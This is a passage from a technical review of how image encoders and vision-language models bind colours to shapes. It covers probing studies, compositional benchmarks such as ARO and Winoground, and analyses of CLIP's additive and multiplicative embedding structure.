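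Judging by these probes, the summary token lost about half of the binding information. The deep probe had about 46 times as many parameters as the quadratic one but recovered only 1.5 bits more. That suggests there was little left to find, though a different probe might do better. The summary token recorded features much better than bindings. Compared with always giving the most common answer, the deep probe removed 91% of the errors about which colours and shapes were present, but only 64% of the errors about objects.

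The spatial tokens kept nearly all the information about which colour went with which shape. When an object was present, the attention probe almost always gave its largest weight to a patch on that object. The drawings made this fairly easy because the objects never overlapped, so a token over a red square didn't also have to encode a neighbour.

### What the quadratic structure means

The linear probe found almost nothing in the summary token beyond the features themselves, which rules out some ways the token might store the pairing. If the token had a clear, separate direction for each combination, as in a conjunctive code, a linear probe could read each one. It could also read a grid made by multiplying colour and shape vectors, because each cell of the grid is a weighted sum of the stored numbers.

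A code based on tags would explain why products are necessary. Suppose the encoder gives each object an arbitrary tag, perhaps based on its location, and stores the object's colour and shape separately, each with that tag. If a scene has a red square tagged *t*₁ and a blue circle tagged *t*₂, one matrix could retrieve the tags of everything red and another the tags of all squares. Both would give *t*₁. If the tags have length one and are at right angles, the dot product of the two results is 1, so there is a red square. For a red circle, the dot product is *t*₁·*t*₂, which is 0. A linear probe can't make this comparison because it would have to detect particular tags, which change from picture to picture.

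Huang and colleagues tested a probe of this general form. Its score for a red square is (*U*_red *x*)·(*V*_square *x*) + *b*, with the same matrix *U*_red for every red object and the same *V*_square for every square. The probe had a sixth as many parameters as quadratic probes with separate weights for each object, but its loss was 24.4 bits, only 2.4 bits higher than theirs. So colour and shape parts that are reused across objects can recover most of the pairing that the quadratic probes found. Huang and colleagues call this a conjunctive encoding, but it isn't a conjunctive code in the sense used here. The result also doesn't show that the encoder uses tags, since other codes could produce the same products.

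The linear probe's failure may also depend on how crowded the drawings were. Linear probes can recover the pairing from CLIP's image vector when a picture contains only two objects.

### Occlusion, resolution and the number of attributes

To compare different kinds of pictures, Huang and colleagues joined the summary token to the average of the spatial tokens. The percentages below describe this compressed version of the encoder's output, not the separate tokens that a VLM normally receives. They all refer to information about which features belong together, beyond which features are present.

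Occlusion lowered the score for DINOv2-Large. In CLEVR scenes with four colours and three shapes, it fell from 58.7% with the camera at its highest to 45.0% with the camera at its lowest, where objects in front hid more of those behind. Some of the drop probably came from missed objects, because in the most occluded example a red cube covers nearly all of a grey one.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found no such effect in photographs, but used a different measure. Singal tested how well a probe could judge whether two patches belonged to the same object. The probe scored 8 to 10 points higher on partly hidden objects, but the difference nearly disappeared when Singal compared objects of equal size. The two results are compatible, because an encoder may group an object's visible patches correctly and still fail to record its shape.

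Singal's study also leaves some doubt about whether the encoder records the pairing for large objects. The probe recognised that two patches came from the same object 97.5% of the time when the object covered two to four patches, but only 61.6% of the time when it covered 64 or more, mainly because patches that were far apart were harder to link. Experiments with small drawn shapes don't test this. However, patches at opposite ends of a bus might each contain its colour and enough context to identify a bus, so the encoder may still record the pairing even if the probe fails to link them.

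Higher resolution helped, though not equally on every dataset. The table compares DINOv2-Large with two versions of CLIP, one that divides images 224 pixels wide into 256 patches and another that divides images 336 pixels wide into 576.

| Pictures | DINOv2-Large | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, seven colours and seven shapes | 41.8% | 47.7% | 56.4% |
| CLEVR | 61.0% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
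| Photographs, colours | 41.8% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| Photographs, common attributes | 47.0% | 39.9% | 45.6% |

The gain was 8.7 points for the drawings and less than one point for CLEVR and for colours in photographs. Finer patches probably help most when a picture contains many small objects.

When Huang and colleagues increased the number of colours and shapes from one to seven each, the lower-resolution CLIP recorded a smaller percentage of the pairing. This percentage fell much more slowly than the number of possible scenes grew, which was exponential. They also let the number of objects grow with the number of combinations, up to 24 objects for seven colours and seven shapes, so crowding may explain the decline just as well as the larger choice of attributes does.

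The photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have labelled objects and their attributes. Huang and colleagues used about 50,000 of them, with the 20 most frequent kinds of object and either 20 colours or 20 common attributes. The scores are similar to those for the drawings but less exact. To estimate the initial uncertainty, the researchers had to assume that objects occur independently, although cars and roads, for example, often appear together. They also treated a missing label as a separate attribute value.

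### Small targets among distractors

DINOv2 was trained without captions, whereas most of the VLMs discussed so far use encoders from the CLIP and SigLIP families. In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026), Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan tested those encoders with a single small target in a crowded picture.

The target was a red, yellow or purple circle or triangle, and the probe had to say which of the six combinations it was. The picture was 384 pixels wide, and the target measured 14 pixels from centre to edge. Between 10 and 50 other objects surrounded it, including one to three of each of these lures:

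- objects with the target's shape in a colour that targets never have
- objects with the other target shape, also in such a colour
- objects with the target's colour in a shape that targets never have.

To check that a probe had read the pairing, the researchers made 9,366 altered pictures in which the target swapped its colour, its shape or both with other objects, so the number of objects of each colour and each shape stayed the same. They credited a probe only if it classified both the original and the altered picture correctly, which would happen 2.8% of the time by chance.

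The experiment compared four ways of reducing the encoder's output to one vector before a small network classified it. The first used the encoder's own summary vector, and the second used a plain average of all the spatial tokens. The third, the foveated probe, used a learned query to give some tokens more weight than others, but was not given the target's location. It is named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. The fourth averaged only the tokens at the target's true location, to estimate the best achievable result.

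The natural-image test used 11,251 pairs of questions about photographs. The questions in each pair, such as "What color is the above animal?" and "What color is the below animal?", asked for the colours of two objects of the same kind but different colours. Here the foveated probe computed its query from the question. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which both answers were right.

| Test and information used | SigLIP | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
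|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings: summary vector | 3.2% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| Drawings: average of all tokens | 3.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Drawings: foveated probe | 93.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Drawings: target's true location | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Photographs: question only | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Photographs: summary vector | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Photographs: average of all tokens | 4.3% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
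| Photographs: foveated probe | 17.0% | 17.7% | 25.4% |
| Photographs: target's true location | 33.0% | 31.3% | 37.8% |

In the drawings, all three encoders recorded the target's colour and shape almost perfectly at its location. A single query could find the target even with a compositional code, because an object that matches both colour and shape scores higher than one that matches only one of them.

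Averaging the tokens dilutes this information. If an alteration changes *M* of *N* tokens by an average of Δ and leaves the rest unchanged, the average of all tokens changes by (*M*/*N*)Δ. SigLIP produces 729 tokens, and a target of this size affects about nine of them at most, so the change shrinks to roughly 1%. Every other object also affects the average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues divided how much a vector varied when only the distractors changed by how much it changed when the target did. For SigLIP's average, this ratio rose from about 7 with 10 to 19 distractors to about 15 with 40 or more. For the foveated probe, it stayed near 0.3.

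The averaged and summary vectors may contain some information about pairing despite the near-zero scores. On the unaltered pictures, the probe that read SigLIP's average was right 66% of the time with 10 to 19 distractors and 45% with 40 or more, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. It seems to have relied on counting, since more lures with the target's shape raised its accuracy from 38% to 67%, while more lures with the other target shape lowered it from 67% to 42%. A probe that learns to count shapes will fail on the altered pictures even if its vector holds some information about pairing. Huang and colleagues found such information in DINOv2's summary token, using probes trained on a task where counting helped less.

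Some of the dilution occurs even when the task doesn't involve pairing colour with shape. In another test, every object was black, the target was about half as big, and the probe only had to tell a circle from a triangle. With SigLIP, a probe using the average of all tokens scored 59% on paired pictures, compared with 94% for the foveated probe and 25% for guessing.

The scores for photographs are harder to interpret. If the errors are independent, getting both answers right 33% of the time corresponds to about 57% accuracy on each question. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to inaccurate boxes, unreliable colour labels and objects with several colours. The true-location score also may not measure what the full picture's tokens contain. The main text describes it as an average of the tokens inside the object's box, but the appendix describes cropping the object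 and enlarging it before encoding. The comparison between the foveated probe and the plain average avoids this problem because both used the same tokens. The foveated probe did four to seven times as well.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Both studies show that the pairing can be read from the spatial tokens, but not that a VLM uses it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this. A probe is trained only to find red squares, with thousands of labelled examples, while the language model has to extract the same information using what it learned in general training.

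A probe can easily read information that has no effect on the model's answer. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) asked VLMs to match a marked shape in one picture with its copy in another. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, while a probe on its vectors at the answer position was right 64% of the time. Removing or amplifying the part of the vectors that the probe relied on changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. This experiment tested comparison between two pictures, and it altered the language model's vectors rather than the encoder's. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a change along a probe's direction worked in Chameleon-7B but had no selective effect in BAGEL.

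There is better evidence that the model uses what the encoder records about colour and shape. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams with lettered nodes, asking for the colour or shape of node A. At first their probes could score well by reading whatever colour a patch contained, without identifying the node. Adding training diagrams that had no node A removed this shortcut. They then found the patches from which a probe could read the answer and replaced those patches' vectors with an average vector. In the encoder's late layers, this lowered accuracy on node shape by 56 points more than replacing the same number of random patches. For node colour in flowcharts, the difference was 75 points.

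The answers depended on those patches. But overwriting a patch removes everything in it, including the node's colour and letter, so any model that used information from node A would do worse. The test shows where the model gets the information, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on the pairing in the form that the probe reads.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, reached a different conclusion about location. They corrupted pictures, restored one token at a time, and measured how much of the original output returned. Across CLIP and six VLMs, a token's influence correlated at less than 0.1 with its overlap with the target object. But their measure of overlap makes a low correlation likely. It divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a large box scores close to zero. Some influential tokens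 still lay completely outside the target, so the object's own patches may not hold all the relevant information.

Another approach starts from the model's mistakes. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, examined wrong answers about colour, material and shape in photographs. Their probe checked whether the image tokens inside the object's box, at any layer of the language model, favoured the right answer over its alternatives, and whether they identified the object. On this basis they estimate that the model had the necessary information in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. To allow for mistakes by the probe, they also calculated a lower limit,

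1 − *m*/*m*₋

where *m* is the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence, and *m*₋ is that share after a change that makes the evidence harder to see, such as blurring. The limits are 77.5% and 61.0%, provided that the altered pictures are a fair guide to how the probe behaves when the information is truly missing.

These figures suggest that better encoders alone would not fix most of the errors in these two models. However, the researchers gave the probe the object's bounding box, while the models had to find the object themselves and may have failed at that step. Veikherman and colleagues therefore tried increasing the model's attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the evidence as when it hadn't.

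An experiment on binding would need to change only the pairing. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, came close with DINOv2. They identified the part of each patch's vector that indicates which other patches belong to the same object, then shuffled that part among the patches. A measure of how accurately the encoder's output could be used to outline individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. They don't claim to have established causation, and they measured how well objects could be outlined rather than how well questions about their colours could be answered.

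Researchers could show a VLM a picture of a red square and a blue circle, then swap red and blue between the two shapes' tokens in the encoder's output. This would change the object code but not the feature code. If the model then called the square blue and the circle red, and random changes of equal size had no such effect, the model would be using the pairing recorded in the tokens. Savietto and colleagues did something similar when they steered one drawn object into another, but they changed colour and shape together, so they didn't isolate the pairing.

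The edit might have to include some of the background. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), swapping only the tokens of coloured squares didn't reliably change a model's answer about their order, but also swapping the strips of background around them did. Researchers could also try to correct a model's wrong answers by strengthening the correct colour in one object's tokens. If that worked, the pairing in the encoder's output had been too weak for the language model to use, even though a probe could read it.

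## Why image and text embeddings can each hold the pairing and still not match

CLIP often fails to match a picture to the right caption when two captions differ only in which colour goes with which shape. Experiments that examined the image vector and the caption vector separately found the pairing in both, at least for scenes with two objects. Several researchers had earlier concluded that the vectors record colours and shapes without their pairing. The matching fails because CLIP's two encoders record the pairing in different ways, and cosine similarity doesn't convert one form into the other.

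### The "bag of words" finding

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether CLIP treats a caption as a bag of words, a list without order or grammar. The attribute test in their benchmark, ARO, has 28,748 items. Each item shows a crop of a photograph containing two objects and offers two captions, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and a version in which "crouched" and "open" have changed places. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. BLIP, another model that scores pictures against text, reached 88%.

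CLIP's training seldom requires the image and text embeddings to agree on which attribute belongs to which object. If only one picture in a batch shows a cat and a door, those two words are enough to match it to its caption. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard datasets, most models still matched pictures and captions almost as well as before.

The cat and door example also shows a weakness of ARO. A model can reject the wrong caption without looking at the picture, because doors don't crouch.

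Thrush, Jiang and colleagues had already found a way to prevent this in *Winoground* (2022). Each of their 400 items has two pictures and two captions made of the same words, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model passes the caption test only if it picks the right caption for both pictures, so a model that always chooses the more natural caption fails. The strictest test also requires it to pick the right picture for both captions. A model that assigned scores at random would pass the caption test a quarter of the time and the strictest test a sixth of the time. None of the 12 models tested did much better than chance.

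But a model can fail a Winoground item for reasons unrelated to binding. For example, the caption "it starts with Z and ends with A" goes with a picture of a zebra. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

SugarCrepe, a 2023 benchmark, again uses single pictures, but its wrong captions are fluent and make sense. For a picture of "a white train with a yellow front running on rails", the wrong caption swaps white and yellow. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2026) report in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* that a small version of CLIP scored 62% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions, 73% on those that added something and 80% on those that replaced something.

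Making the wrong captions sensible did not remove every shortcut. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe. Rules that used only the captions, such as choosing by length or by probability under a language model, did about as well as CLIP. For example, length could help when SugarCrepe's wrong caption was made by adding a detail, because adding "and carrots" to a caption about broccoli and noodles makes it longer.

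Lewis, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, avoided these problems with computer-generated scenes, in which a red cube is no more natural than a yellow one. For a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, CLIP had to choose among five labels:

- yellow sphere (correct)
- yellow cube
- red sphere
- blue cube
- purple cylinder

A model that recognised every colour and shape but not their pairing could rule out the last two labels and guess among the rest, so it would be right a third of the time. In two-object scenes, CLIP was right 27%, 7% and 31% of the time on three groups of colour–shape combinations. With only one object in the picture, it was right 92% to 98% of the time on the equivalent groups. In the third two-object group, 98% of its mistakes had either the colour or the shape right, as you would expect if it were swapping attributes.

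Koishigarina and colleagues criticise these labels for describing only one of the two objects, since CLIP learned from captions that describe whole pictures. If a picture shows a yellow sphere and a red cube, the wrong label "yellow cube" mentions something about both objects, whereas the correct label "yellow sphere" leaves the cube out. The researchers therefore used complete captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube", but CLIP's choices were still close to random.

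### Reading each vector separately

Koishigarina and colleagues tested whether the pairing was missing or just hard to compare. They trained linear probes on CLIP's image vectors and, separately, on its caption vectors, leaving the encoders unchanged. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on.

The researchers used three sets of pictures, with two objects in each picture. One set follows CLEVR. Another, PUG:SPAR, shows animals with unusual colours or surfaces, but the animal on the left is always blue or grassy and the one on the right is always red or stony. Because a probe could predict an animal's colour from its position, they made a third set, PUG:SPARE, in which position and colour are unrelated.

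| Test | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP chooses between the right and the swapped caption | 56% | 51% | 50% |
| Probe reads an object's attribute from the image vector | 96% | 99% | 95% |
| Probe reads an object's attribute from the caption vector | 100% | 99% | 100% |

CLEVR and PUG:SPARE have eight colours, so random guesses would be right about 12% of the time. That makes the probes look more impressive than they are. A probe that knew which two colours were in a CLEVR scene, but not which object had which, would only have to choose between them. It would be right half the time when the colours differed and always when they were the same, which happens in an eighth of the scenes. Its accuracy would be

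7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 ≈ 56%

with no information about the pairing at all.

To check this, Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders of the same design, starting from random values, to report which colours a scene contained but not which objects had them. Probes on these encoders scored 66% for pictures and 85% for captions. Both figures are above 56%, so some of the pairing survived even though the training did not require it. It can also survive in untrained encoders. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that, on PUG:SPARE, linear probes could identify both objects from the vectors of untrained encoders 71% of the time for pictures and 60% for captions.

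CLIP's scores should therefore be compared with the control's, at 96% against 66% for pictures and 100% against 85% for captions. CLIP's image vector clearly contains more of the pairing than the control's. The perfect score for captions is less surprising, because a caption such as "blue cylinder and red cube" puts each colour just before its object, so an encoder that keeps some word order will keep some of the pairing.

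As the number of objects rose from two to ten, the probes' accuracy stayed above 80% for captions but fell from about 90% to about 60% for pictures. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring. A scene with ten objects usually contains several cubes, and an answer counted as correct only if it gave all their colours.

Koishigarina and colleagues also adapted Campbell and colleagues' conjunctive search task. A linear probe on CLIP's image vector was more than 80% accurate at detecting a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, with up to 35 objects. CLIP itself stayed at chance when choosing between captions with and without the red sphere. Counting may have helped the probe, since adding a red sphere makes the red objects outnumber the cubes by one. But with 35 objects, this would have required a very precise count.

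Koishigarina and colleagues point out that LLaVA-1.5 did poorly on this kind of search, although it uses the same CLIP image encoder. The encoder is unlikely to be the cause if a probe can find the target from even its single summary vector.

### A linear map between the two codes

If both vectors contain the pairing, it should be possible to translate one code into the other. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied CLIP's caption vector *t* by a matrix *A* before comparing it with the image vector *v*, so that the score became *v*·(*At*) instead of *v*·*t*. They trained only *A*, which has about 590,000 numbers, compared with 428 million in CLIP. They started with the identity matrix, which leaves *t* unchanged, and trained it on pictures with both correct and swapped captions.

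On new combinations of two objects, accuracy rose from 58% to 95% for CLEVR, from 53% to 97% for PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% for PUG:SPARE. The transposed matrix could have been applied to the image embedding instead, because *v*·(*At*) equals (*A*ᵀ*v*)·*t*. Training on correct captions alone, without the swapped ones, gave the same accuracy on CLEVR and PUG:SPAR and 90% on PUG:SPARE, probably because the scenes were so alike that other pictures' captions already served as near misses.

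A matrix can't add information about the scene, so the caption vectors must already have contained the pairing. But the two encoders' rules for pairing colour with shape may still differ by more than a change of coordinates. CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape, and PUG:SPARE has 96, whereas each vector has 768 numbers. A matrix of that size has room to match each combination separately, linking "red cube" in the captions with red cubes in the pictures, "blue cube" with blue cubes, and so on.

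Testing for a general rule requires leaving some combinations out of the training pictures. Lewis and colleagues had done this when they trained CLIP itself on their two-object scenes. It scored 87% on the combinations in its training set but only 0.25% on new ones. Guessing among five labels would score 20%, so the model had probably learned to reject any combination that had never been the right answer. The linear map scored only 1.29% on the same split, but it scored 94.3% when Koishigarina and colleagues divided the scenes so that every combination appeared in training.

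The gains on photographs were also smaller. For a small version of CLIP, a map trained on COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, raised accuracy from 63% to 69% on ARO's attribute test and from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe's swapped captions. Retraining all of CLIP on altered captions gave 71% and 75%. The map also made CLIP worse at naming single objects. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, fell from 56% to 46%.

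### Two objects and eighteen

The near-perfect probe results may not contradict those of Huang and colleagues, because the two experiments tested for very different amounts of information. Huang and colleagues found that DINOv2's summary token held less than half of the binding information in their drawings, and that a linear probe recovered almost none of it beyond the colours and shapes themselves.

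In a scene with two objects, someone who knows the colours needs at most one more bit to assign them to the objects. In Huang and colleagues' drawings of 18 objects, someone who knew all the colours and shapes would still need 32.9 bits to work out which colour went with which shape. The summary token supplied 13.9 of those bits, far more than the one bit a two-object scene could require.

The probes also had different tasks. Koishigarina and colleagues specified that there was a cube and had the probe predict its colour. Huang and colleagues had their probes identify which objects were present, and penalised uncertain answers as well as wrong ones.

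The encoders differed too, but this probably matters less. Linear probes that Uselis and colleagues trained on a smaller version of DINOv2 identified both objects in 92% of two-object CLEVR scenes and about 97% of flat drawings. Huang and colleagues found that CLIP also recorded only around half of the pairing in crowded drawings, by their measure. The number of objects therefore seems to explain most of the difference. Koishigarina and colleagues found a decline between two and ten objects, which is consistent with this.

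### What CLIP adds up

Uselis and colleagues asked how CLIP's vectors represent the pairing. They define an encoder's binding function as the rule that maps a description of a scene, such as "red square and blue circle", to the vector the encoder produces for it. CLIP has one binding function for pictures and another for captions.

They computed a vector for each object, such as a red square, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contained it. The sum of two objects' vectors predicted 90% to 92% of the variation between scenes for captions and 75% to 84% for PUG:SPARE pictures. The higher figure in each range comes from computing a separate average for each position an object could take.

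The sums also allowed editing, by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. An edit succeeded if the resulting vector's nearest match was the intended new scene. For CLEVR pictures, this happened almost every time when the two objects in the scene differed in both colour and shape. When they shared one or the other, the success rate fell to 38% for the small CLIP and about 10% for the large one. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the shared attribute makes it hard to remove one object without disturbing the other, much as Campbell and colleagues argue for VLMs.

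They tried the same approach on 625 more realistic pictures from an image generator, such as a striped mug beside a floral vase. Using the sum of two object vectors, they retrieved the right scene 81% of the time from four candidates, one of which had the patterns swapped.

The object vectors are themselves mostly sums. The vector for a red square is close to a vector for red plus a vector for square, and sums of this kind account for up to 84% of the variation between captions and 71% between pictures. If that were all, CLIP would have a purely compositional code, and swapping the colours would leave the total unchanged. But each object vector also has a part that belongs to the combination. Writing *e*₍red square₎ for this part, the vector for a red square is

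*r* + *s* + *e*₍red square₎

Uselis and colleagues tested whether the extra part carries the pairing by subtracting the colour and shape vectors from each scene. Probes could then hardly tell which attributes were present, with accuracy falling from 94% to 5% for pictures. Their accuracy at identifying objects fell much less, from 96% to 85% for pictures and from 100% to 99% for captions. Subtracting the complete object vectors reduced object accuracy to 4% or less for both pictures and captions.

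This decomposition shows how CLIP can have the pairing on both sides and still choose captions at random. Take a picture of a red square and a blue circle, a second picture with the colours swapped, and a caption for each. In the image vectors, the two pictures differ only by

*E* = *e*₍red square₎ + *e*₍blue circle₎ − *e*₍blue square₎ − *e*₍red circle₎

because the parts for red, blue, square and circle cancel. The caption vectors differ by a corresponding *D*, made from the text encoder's own extra parts. Leaving aside small differences in the vectors' lengths, CLIP can choose correctly for both pictures only if *E*·*D* is positive. If *E* and *D* are at right angles, it prefers the same caption for both pictures and is right about exactly one of them. That gives 50%, even though a probe could read *E* from the pictures and *D* from the captions without difficulty.

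The linear map helps by turning *D* towards *E*. Koishigarina and colleagues compared the weights that their image probes and caption probes learned for the same questions. Across the three sets of pictures, the cosine similarity between these weights was 0.09 to 0.20 before the map and 0.65 to 0.78 after it.

### Why the rule for one object doesn't extend to the next

Training on enough pictures of red squares would align the extra parts of the image and text embeddings for "red square". But to handle a combination missing from its training, each encoder needs a rule that produces the extra part from the colour and the shape. Uselis and colleagues investigated whether CLIP has such a rule.

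The researchers trained a small neural network to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, encoded as ones and zeros. The network had a single hidden layer of between 64 and 4,096 units. They trained it on scenes built from 10% to 90% of the possible objects, then tested it on scenes built entirely from the others. If CLIP follows a simple rule, the network should learn it and do well on the new objects, so the researchers treat failure on those objects as a sign that the rule is complex.

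They scored the predictions with probes trained on CLIP's real vectors. The table shows the best result from all the networks, so it is a generous estimate.

| Encoder | Colours and shapes recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, pictures | 97% | 17% |
| CLIP, captions | 100% | 21% |
| DINOv2, pictures | 100% | 10% |

The network learned how CLIP represents red and how it represents squares, but not what CLIP adds for a red square. Two kinds of predictor based on decision trees did no better.

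Uselis and colleagues argue that this irregularity keeps the two encoders' embeddings from matching. Few simple rules would fit all the training examples, so two encoders that each learned a simple rule would probably learn the same one, and their embeddings would match on new combinations too. If each encoder handles combinations case by case, nothing makes their embeddings match on combinations absent from training. The linear map's near-zero scores on new combinations fit this argument.

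The argument explains failure on new combinations better than it explains CLIP's failure on familiar ones. CLIP's 400 million image-text training pairs must have included many red cubes and blue balls, yet it performed at chance on these too. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave a more likely reason for this failure, which is that training rarely rewarded CLIP for matching colours to the right shapes.

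The measure of complexity is also limited because, as Uselis and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on the kind of predictor. The picture sets also contained few distinct objects, only 24 in CLEVR, which gave the network little to infer a rule from. The text encoder did only slightly better with a larger vocabulary, so the small number of objects is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Multiplicative rules

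The same researchers then trained pairs of encoders from scratch to see whether embedding models can learn a rule that extends to new objects. They used lists of symbols as scenes instead of pictures so they could control exactly which objects appeared in training. With 400 possible objects, the encoders needed to see about half before they could reliably recognise the rest. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest set, of 125,000 objects, accuracy on new objects jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share seen in training rose from 30% to 40%. Encoders trained on simple images of coloured squares with coloured borders gave similar results.

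An embedding model can therefore learn to bind attributes to objects, but these experiments don't show that CLIP would do so with more data. The training questions named single objects or attributes, whereas CLIP's captions describe whole scenes. The questions also included wrong objects made by swapping attributes, so training consistently rewarded correct pairings in a way that CLIP's training did not.

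Even small networks could easily predict the output of the successful encoders. Uselis and colleagues compared several formulas and found that adding the attribute vectors was enough to recognise colours and shapes but not objects. Formulas that also multiplied the vectors, number by number, could recognise new objects too.

A small example shows why multiplication works. Suppose red is (2, 1), blue is (1, 3), square is (1, 2) and circle is (3, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers gives these vectors:

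| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (2, 2) | (6, 1) |
| Blue | (1, 6) | (3, 3) |

A red square and a blue circle add up to (5, 5), while a red circle and a blue square add up to (7, 7), so the total depends on the pairing. The rule also determines the entry for a new combination. Someone who knew only the other three entries could calculate the blue circle by multiplying the red circle by the blue square and dividing by the red square, which gives 6 × 1 ÷ 2 = 3 for the first number and 1 × 6 ÷ 2 = 3 for the second.

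So if an image encoder and a text encoder both use a rule of this kind and agree on those three objects, they must also agree on the blue circle, even if neither was trained on one. (This requires that none of the numbers is zero.) Adding the attribute vectors would also guarantee agreement, but the totals would no longer depend on the pairing. CLIP's extra parts do depend on the pairing, but they follow no simple rule, so agreement on three objects is no evidence of agreement on the fourth.

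The best-fitting formula differed slightly from this example because it multiplied the attribute vectors of both objects in the scene together. Across about 500 trained models, the ones this formula described well were also the ones that recognised new objects. That correlation doesn't prove that multiplication causes the success, but the arithmetic is a good reason to expect that it does. When Uselis and colleagues fitted the formula to CLIP and DINOv2, it captured the colours and shapes but almost nothing about the objects.

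### How much of the benchmark gains is binding

Scores on ARO have risen a great deal since 2022. Averaged over its four tests, the small CLIP scores about 59% and the linear map 79%. *Flow-CLIP* (2026), which also leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, reaches 85.9%, and the best of the models compared in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reaches 86.9%. In two of the four tests, the model has to pick out a normal caption from scrambled versions, such as "a dirt with a small road on a red moped on a helmet man". A model can learn to do this from text alone. The linear map gained only six points on the attribute test, which is more relevant to binding.

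Even those points may not come from binding. Peng, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, checked how often the attribute-object pairings in ARO's captions also occur in COCO, which many improved versions of CLIP train on. The correct captions overlapped with COCO 79.8% of the time and the swapped ones 41.8%, so a model can gain accuracy by choosing the more familiar caption.

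It is possible to work out roughly how far that would get it. Suppose a rule ignores the picture, chooses whichever caption overlaps with COCO, and guesses if both do or neither does. If the two percentages refer to whole captions, the rule would be right

1/2 + (0.798 − 0.418)/2 = 69%

of the time, exactly the score of the linear map trained on COCO. This doesn't prove that the map uses the shortcut, but the score alone gives no evidence that it does anything more. Koishigarina and colleagues argue that the gains reflect real binding because a map trained on CC3M, a different collection of web pictures, scored 68%. But ordinary pairings such as green grass are common in any large collection of photographs, so a map trained on CC3M could favour familiar captions too.

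*BindCLIP* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the attribute test measures binding. Its model matches individual words to individual patches of the picture. When the researchers removed the information about which word went with which patch, accuracy on the attribute test rose by 0.9 points. They conclude that the model can answer these items from what is present in the picture.

Peng and colleagues also built synthetic scenes in which all, some or none of the captions' pairings had appeared in training. Accuracy fell at each step for all nine versions of CLIP they tested. Two other benchmarks based on real images showed broadly the same decline, with more noise. When they restricted ARO to items where either all or none of the pairings occur in COCO, so that familiarity no longer favoured the right caption, the ranking of the methods changed. Some methods that had appeared to bind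 better than their rivals had evidently benefited more from familiar pairings.

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* suggests that CLIP handles a different kind of new combination well, pictures of objects that never occurred together in its training data. CLIP's performance depended on how often each object had appeared separately in that data. A model can recognise a new mixture of objects without binding anything, just as the networks that imitated CLIP could identify the colours and shapes of new objects but not how they were paired.

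Peng and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report results separately for items without the familiarity shortcut. That will be hard to do precisely with ARO, because only 1.2% of its attribute items, or about 345, contain no pairing from COCO. A score on that few items has a margin of error of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the linear map's gain.

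## How the language model looks up the colour of a particular object

A VLM's language model receives the spatial tokens and doesn't depend on CLIP's matching score. To name a square's colour, it has to find the tokens that belong to the square. Several studies have found that VLMs first work out where the square is, then use that location to fetch the colour.

The place acts as an index, a label that identifies an object regardless of its colour or shape, just as the number on a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it. With an index, a model can use the same code for red in every object and still keep track of which object is red.

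### Binding IDs in text models

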